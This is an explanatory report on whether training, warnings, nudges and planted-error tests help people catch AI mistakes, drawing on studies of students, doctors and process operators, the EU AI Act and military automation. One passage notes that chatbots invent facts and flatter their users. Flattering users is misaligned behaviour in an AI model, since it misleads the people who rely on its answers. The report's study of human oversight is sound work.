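| Science or medical claim | 24% | 0% |
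| Claim from an advocacy group | 14% | 1% |

Before the lessons, 1% to 3% of students in each group earned the top mark on any given type of item. The lessons worked, but afterward the taught students earned the top mark on only about one item in four.

The marking scheme exaggerates how much the students' judgment improved. A student who distrusted a fake story without looking anything up scored one out of four, and the taught students knew to mention their searches. The table therefore mostly shows how many students adopted the method. It also combines true and false items, so it can't show whether students believed fewer false claims or doubted fewer true ones.

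Knowing how the media work had done little to make the students check. Before the course, they answered about 74% of questions on the subject correctly, but only 7% of them searched beyond the page and reached the right conclusion on at least one of the four items.

Lateral reading has also worked with younger students. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high-school teachers in an urban district, who then taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course. Their students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content. A separate paper, *Lateral reading* (2021), reports that college students learned the method in an online course they took in their own time.

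An on-screen reminder does less than a course. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments in which 5,387 participants each judged whether a Facebook post was scientifically valid. Some first saw a pop-up with tips on lateral reading. The pop-up made people more likely to use the method, but it improved their accuracy only when they did not know the source of the post, possibly because they already had an opinion of the sources they knew. If so, a reminder might do little for people judging an assistant they have used since childhood, because they would already have an opinion of it.

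All these studies predate ChatGPT, and the method needs some adapting for chatbots. Looking for the original works well with citations, because a search will usually show if a cited court case or book does not exist. Investigating the publisher is much less useful, since the same chatbot gives both right and wrong answers. The user has to check the claim itself against a source that does not depend on the chatbot. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is like reading a website's own "About" page, which one fact-checker called "profoundly not helpful".

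### Lessons about AI

A lesson about how AI works is easier to give than a course in checking, and schools can add one to almost any subject. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a very short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. All of them read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. About half also read about how it generates text, its limitations and how to use it wisely, and saw screenshots of real mistakes. On average, this group spent just over four minutes reading, while the rest, who served as the control group, spent just under one.

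The students then worked on eight maths puzzles meant for pupils about five years younger. Each puzzle came with ChatGPT's answer and working, and four of the answers were wrong. Students could accept ChatGPT's answer or choose from four others.

| | AI lesson (19 students) | No lesson (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 49% | 56% |
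| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 37% | 19% |
| Acceptance gap | 14 points | 25 points |

Students who had read the lesson rejected significantly more right answers. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap between how often they accepted right answers and wrong ones was about ten points narrower, so the lesson may have left them worse calibrated.

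The experiment had too few students to support the flat conclusion in its title. Based on the published averages, the 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect on over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But acceptance of right answers fell by 18 points, and an equal fall for wrong answers is well within that interval. The lesson may therefore have made students less willing to accept ChatGPT's answers in general, without making them better at spotting the wrong ones.

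The students' behaviour on individual puzzles suggests that the lesson did not get many of them to read ChatGPT's working. One puzzle asked which of several objects was the heaviest, and ChatGPT's working gave one of them a weight of minus 200 grams. Nineteen of the 36 students accepted its answer. They could have spotted the mistake by reading the working, without knowing anything about language models.

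Students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT 69 times, but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Many of them seem to have doubted ChatGPT without being able to solve the puzzle themselves, and a lesson about AI can't teach them to solve it.

Simply telling people to be suspicious may do harm. In two image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, participants received AI advice that got worse during the session. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a report by their research centre, TRR 318, urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it. But Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

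A longer lesson that included practical techniques had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop for middle-school students, and AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* gives the details. The workshop explained why chatbots invent facts and flatter their users, and taught habits such as adding context to a request and asking follow-up questions. Afterwards, 116 students used a chatbot for a set of science tasks; 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Of the attendees, 59% asked follow-up questions, compared with 28% of the others. The attendees also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

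That improvement in accuracy is encouraging because, if most of the answers were right, becoming more suspicious of all of them would not have produced it. But we can't tell from overall accuracy whether the students caught more errors, accepted more right answers, or both. Their confidence about AI did not predict how well they used it.

Lessons can also teach people which questions to ask an AI system. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults without university degrees a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, willingness to ask it higher-risk questions averaged 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in a control group. Willingness to ask lower-risk questions did not change. This pattern is closer to what Lee and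 See call specificity than to general distrust, but the study measured only what people intended to do. The lesson would not help someone who had already asked a risky question to judge the reply.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Training that lasts longer than four minutes or two hours might work better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

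The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The doctors ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty set.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the faulty set was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group averaged about 62% on the other three. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group did. The harm to those who read the faulty advice was therefore probably even greater.

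The trial shows that 20 hours of training do not make doctors immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. Untrained doctors might have averaged 62% on the faulty cases too, or only 40%. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify*, describes a study of how much automation bias doctors show when they use ChatGPT, not of how well the course works.

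A companion trial suggests that trained doctors can also rely on a language model too little. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared trained doctors who could use a model with trained doctors who had only conventional resources. Among the 58 who completed the trial, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Some of them may have rejected its good suggestions, and others may not have asked for what they needed. Because every doctor in the trial had taken the training, it can't show whether training reduced or increased this under-reliance.

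### Practice with a machine that fails

Engineers who train the operators of automated plants have long had another option, letting the automation fail during practice. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for ignoring instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

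All the students first learned to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the aid. The researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice. For the others, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only been told that the aid could fail, 80% overlooked this fault until the system was in a dangerous state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail during practice. Both groups had learned to find faults by hand and had received the same warning, so the difference came from that experience of failure.

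When the aid later missed another fault, similar shares of the two groups overlooked it, 22% and 18%. The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the training. This kind of training is therefore most valuable where the first failure could be a disaster.

Experiencing missed alarms taught students to watch for them, but not to check the aid's diagnosis when it did raise an alarm. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In both groups, students looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

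Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had found the reverse in a related experiment, where the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. They reported that trainees who had met these errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received a warning, but did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid was silent. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants followed a false diagnosis in the test. That is five of about two dozen people, too few to show much about whether the training prevented such errors.

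Checking did not always prevent mistakes, either. Of the students who followed the false diagnosis in the missed-alarm experiment, 20% had looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people in such cases may see the contradictory evidence and decide to believe the machine, or may look at the evidence without really taking it in. More checking would help with neither problem, so trainees also need to practise interpreting what they find and acting on it.

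Manzey also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. His experiments support a less pessimistic view, since practice with failures sharply reduced one type of error. But the tests took place on the same day as the practice, so the effect may not last. The students who had experienced missed alarms also called up about a third more readings per minute when nothing was wrong, which is extra work. Bahner and her co-authors measured only over-reliance, so we don't know whether these students also rejected more correct diagnoses.

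The closest equivalent with chatbots is the feedback Jones and his colleagues gave students, which taught them which adviser to follow but not which answers to reject. A better exercise would mix right and wrong answers from the same chatbot, then show students which were wrong and how they could have found out. It would also have to cover several types of error, because if chatbot users learn as narrowly as the spacecraft operators did, someone who has practised catching invented references may still miss a faulty calculation.

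### Changing the task instead

An organisation can also change how its staff receive advice, without training them. One popular idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This forces them to think about the problem and makes any disagreement with the machine obvious.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI and its limitations, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, used an AI chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, with the largest gains among those who had started out weakest. It got worse for 26, who abandoned a better ranking they had written down before seeing the AI's advice.

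The students also had trouble telling good influence from bad. Students whose accuracy fell and students whose accuracy rose both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. No group saw the AI's advice first, so the exercise can't show whether answering first prevented any errors, but it does show that answering first is not enough to stop people from giving up a right answer. Jones and his colleagues' participants had also answered every question before they talked to the chatbot, and many switched to wrong answers.

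Organisations may still have other reasons to require staff to answer first. The answers record what staff can do unaided, so a decline in skill would show up. Answering first also keeps staff practising, as in the more successful tutoring trials, where students had to attempt a problem before they got help.

A more direct approach is to tell people which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating produced by three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points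 higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Because the doctors were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the cues helped people who had already had training. The score combines cases with sound and faulty advice, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rejecting errors and how much from accepting good recommendations. The cues also gave the doctors a second machine output to trust. If three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would turn green, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it would have even less reason to look further.

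Paying people to be right has had mixed results. Panizza and his colleagues doubled the 70 pence fee for participants who judged their post correctly, which improved accuracy overall, and adding the pop-up improved it further. But The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment where the chatbot was usually wrong and payment helped much less. Paying participants for correct answers raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, while people without AI got 27% right. Many participants still followed the chatbot with money at stake, though they would have done better to ignore it.

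### Which elements have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for practising a specific method of checking. In several classroom studies, students learned lateral reading, while comparison classes that kept their usual lessons hardly used it. Nobody has yet shown that people who learn it make better decisions about chatbot answers, although the middle-school workshop, which also taught practical habits, suggests that they might.

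Good evidence supports the narrower claim that practice with failures prepares people for the first failure of a type they have already met. Warnings without practice have worked least well. Four out of five of the spacecraft operators who had only received a warning missed the first silent failure, and Puppart and Aru's students became more doubtful of right answers without clearly catching more wrong ones. Facts about AI may still help people decide what to check, but these experiments give little reason to expect that teaching facts alone will work.

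Training also has to teach people when checking is worth the trouble. The fact-checkers took 51 seconds on average to find the minimum wage site's official sponsor. Suppose checking a chatbot's answer takes a minute, and one answer in 50 is wrong. Someone who checks everything will spend 50 minutes for each error they find, even if they never miss one. A doctor would think that well worth it for a drug dose, but hardly anyone would do it for film recommendations. If someone asks ten questions a day and a mistake would be serious in only one of them, checking just that one takes a minute a day.

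It is unclear how long any effects of this training last. Brodsky and her co-authors tested their students about two weeks after the last lesson, the spacecraft operators took their test on the day of their training, and Puppart and Aru's students began their puzzles minutes after reading the text. A checking method should at least go out of date more slowly than a list of a chatbot's weaknesses.

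## What oversight rules ask of the people who oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to train the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, but it sets no standard for what those people should be able to do afterwards. Lessons and warnings vary widely in how much they change behaviour, so a duty to train does not guarantee much. An employer who assumes young staff already know when to trust AI may decide they need very little training.

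### Three duties in the AI Act

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them in their work. If a hospital buys software that reads brain scans, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Act classifies many systems used in medicine, education, hiring and credit scoring as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
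|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (current wording since 27 July 2026) |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

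The European Commission's *Article 14* is mostly a rule about product design. It requires providers to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since most of the spacecraft operators who had received only a warning still missed the first silent failure.

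Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A manufacturer can put a warning on the screen, for instance, but it doesn't decide how many scans a radiologist has to read in an hour.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 80% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% will get past both. More will get past in practice because some faces are hard for everyone to tell apart. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

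The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duty to train overseers but leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources for oversight. The requirement that overseers have authority matters because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

Article 4 covers the most people, and the EU has just weakened it. The original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to its preamble, the stricter duty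 did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

Both versions require organisations to take account of their staff's "technical knowledge, experience, education and training". This is sensible, but "experience" could mean experience with AI or experience in the task. A company could cite a new recruit's ten years of using chatbots as a reason to offer less training, although those years may have taught the recruit little about the errors made by the system they will oversee.

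### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It did not change Articles 14 and 26 but postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of these products, the Commission can limit Article 14 where existing safety law gives at least equal protection.

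The high-risk rules cover systems already in use on those dates only if their design later changes significantly, so a private company that keeps using an older, unchanged hiring system may never have to meet the new requirements for the people who oversee it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### What the Act leaves open

Articles 14 and 26 do not specify how much training overseers need or how to test whether it has worked. Deployers must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and must tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them. But neither article explicitly requires anyone to tell overseers about their mistakes, such as approving a wrong output. Without that feedback, overseers may not learn which systems to trust.

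Deployers must keep a system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would often be too short for learning from errors in cancer screening, where a missed tumour may not be discovered for a year or more.

The EU has been much more specific about airport security. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, quotes an EU rule that people who screen cabin baggage should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. CASRA was investigating whether longer sessions might be acceptable, so 20 minutes may not be the ideal limit. But an inspector can check whether an airport is following the rule, and researchers can test whether it helps.

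There are good reasons not to fix a number of training hours in the AI Act. A radiologist and a recruiter need different skills, and the doctors in Pakistan made worse diagnoses when given faulty advice, even after 20 hours of training. A standard for what overseers can do would be more useful than a required number of hours.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to judge compliance. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether the overseer has learned about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect errors and override them correctly. Checklists need few resources, but an organisation could tick every box even if its overseers catch no errors. Observation provides direct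 evidence, but it needs experts, and an organisation might have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff change.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Standards bodies are working on the problem, and the European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. In its *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the amendment, the Commission warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", which suggests that it would not accept the bare minimum.

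### Similar weapons in the US Army and Navy

The AI Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes. The United States launched a separate Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, according to the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should train personnel who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limitations and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

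Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, write that understanding a system will itself reduce automation bias. Steene helped develop the declaration, so this view probably influenced it. The evidence for this view is weak, since West Point cadets and civilians who knew more about AI did not follow its wrong advice any less often. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its life, but it does not call for states to test the people who operate it.

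Military training can also make automation bias worse. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Operators can identify targets and decide when to fire, or let the system do both while they watch and step in if necessary.

The Army encouraged Patriot operators to rely on the system. Guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of "rote drills" when it should have developed judgment. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units mistook coalition aircraft for threats in two incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly fire incidents, a human operator approved the shot, as the system's mode required.

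The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors took part in identifying each radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. Human judgment could fail too. On the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, the crew seem to have missed the correct identification that AEGIS gave them, and they reported a descending military aircraft. The manual also told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not sent the correct signal, so a crew that followed this advice could still shoot down an airliner even if it doubted its equipment.

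This comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it covers only a few incidents in different wars and the two services faced different threats. The Navy manual also dates from after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it may not reflect what that crew had learned. But the comparison suggests that an organisation's instructions can strongly affect how much people rely on a machine. A recruit's childhood habits with chatbots would probably have little effect under a standing order to leave the system in automatic mode.

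Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set qualification standards for users and suggest that users may need to requalify. They contrast this with driver assistance in cars, where an overnight software update can change what the car does, and the driver gets written notes but no exam.

### Whether people can do what the rules ask

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such rules assume an ability that people mostly lack. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, including the first draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight. For instance, police officers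 in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and typically made the outcome worse.

Green also argues that oversight is inherently difficult. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Suppose that an AI system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and that a radiologist working alone would be wrong in 100. If there are only two possible answers and their errors are unrelated, the radiologist will correctly disagree with the AI in 18 cases and wrongly disagree in 98. Overruling the AI at every disagreement would correct nearly all of its errors but introduce far more new ones, so the radiologist has the difficult task of judging which disagreements are correct.

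The problem may be worse with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the agents as they work.

Green acknowledges that oversight sometimes works, citing an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that better design and training could help, but doubts that they could solve the problem. The practical question for any organisation is therefore whether its own overseers can catch its own system's errors, and it can find out by testing the overseers.

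Green proposes requiring government agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will use it. Agencies would have to publish the evidence, get public approval, and keep monitoring the overseers afterwards.

Testing answers only part of his objection. He also argues that human oversight makes harmful systems look acceptable and shifts blame from the officials who chose them to the junior staff who operate them. Even if police caught every false match, they could still be using facial recognition for surveillance that nobody should allow.

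### A test with planted errors

Airports already test baggage screeners while they work. Software adds a stored image of a weapon or other threat to the X-ray pictures of roughly 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the threat was one the software added. If the screener misses an added threat, a message appears. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the approved test images.

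The images train screeners as well as test them. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. People also become less inclined to report something they hardly ever see, and the fictional threats mean that screeners see threats more often.

A hospital could do the same with its brain-scan software. It would mix old scans with known diagnoses into the radiologists' normal work, some with a correct AI reading and some with a wrong one, because measuring the acceptance gap requires both. After the radiologist decides on a test case, the software would reveal that it was a test and show the right answer. It would also keep the planted reading out of patients' records.

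Suppose that a radiologist reviews 50 scans a day, and two of them (4%) are old scans included as a test, one with a wrong reading and one with a right reading. After ten working weeks, the radiologist has rejected 40 of 50 wrong readings and accepted 45 of 50 right ones, for a detection rate of 80% and an acceptance gap of 70 percentage points (90% of right readings accepted minus 20% of wrong ones). The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. After only two weeks, with eight of ten errors caught, it would run from 49% to 94%, which is too wide for us to learn much about one person.

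The hospital would have to keep planting errors for the result to remain valid. If the real system is wrong once in 500 scans, planted errors are about ten times as common as real ones. That probably keeps the radiologist more alert than real errors alone would, so detection might well fall if the planting stopped.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Operators who practised with one type of failure became better at noticing that type but not others, so a high score on obvious mistakes could be misleading. Hospitals could check the resemblance by recording errors discovered later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests something similar for companies that use AI in their own research. They would record defects in a sample of AI-generated work, whether a human had reviewed it, and how long the defects took to find. Testers could then use the errors that reviewers missed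 in the next test. For an AI agent, they would also need to plant errors in the intermediate steps.

The AI Act does not set a pass mark, and a sensible one would depend on how much harm a missed error could do. If the radiologists fell short, the hospital could give them more training and test them again, or allow them more time for each scan. If neither worked, it could follow Green's advice and stop using the software for that decision.
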